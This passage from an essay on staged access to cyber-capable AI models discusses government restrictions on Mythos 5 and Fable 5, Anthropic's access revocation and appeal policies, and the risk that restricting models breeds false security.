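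Governments can also restrict access. The US government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, then about two weeks later let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 trusted American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to Constantin's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (2026). A defender in another country could have passed all of Anthropic's checks and still suddenly lost access.

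Revoking access requires some central control, so the objection applies more strongly to how these companies make decisions than to staged access itself. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion. An independent appeal would help honest applicants without necessarily weakening the checks. The companies could also publish how many applicants they reject and how many accounts they close for misuse, which would give outsiders some of the evidence that the sellers of Cobalt Strike and Nighthawk never provided.

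### False security

Staged access could do harm if people mistake a delay for a solution. In June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-class models. A week later, it announced Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards. The safeguards may have been good enough, but the change shows how quickly a restricted ability can become a public product.

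Anthropic wrote in October that its programme, Glasswing, had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, because finding flaws had become easier while later steps, such as verifying them, still slowed defenders. An organisation that hears only that the most dangerous models are restricted might think it can put off its own repairs. Nobody has measured whether this happens, but slow patching was common long before these models existed.

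Restricting the strongest models also does not prevent attacks that weaker models can already support. Stricter vetting for Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber would not have stopped the FortiGate attacker, who used ordinary commercial AI services.
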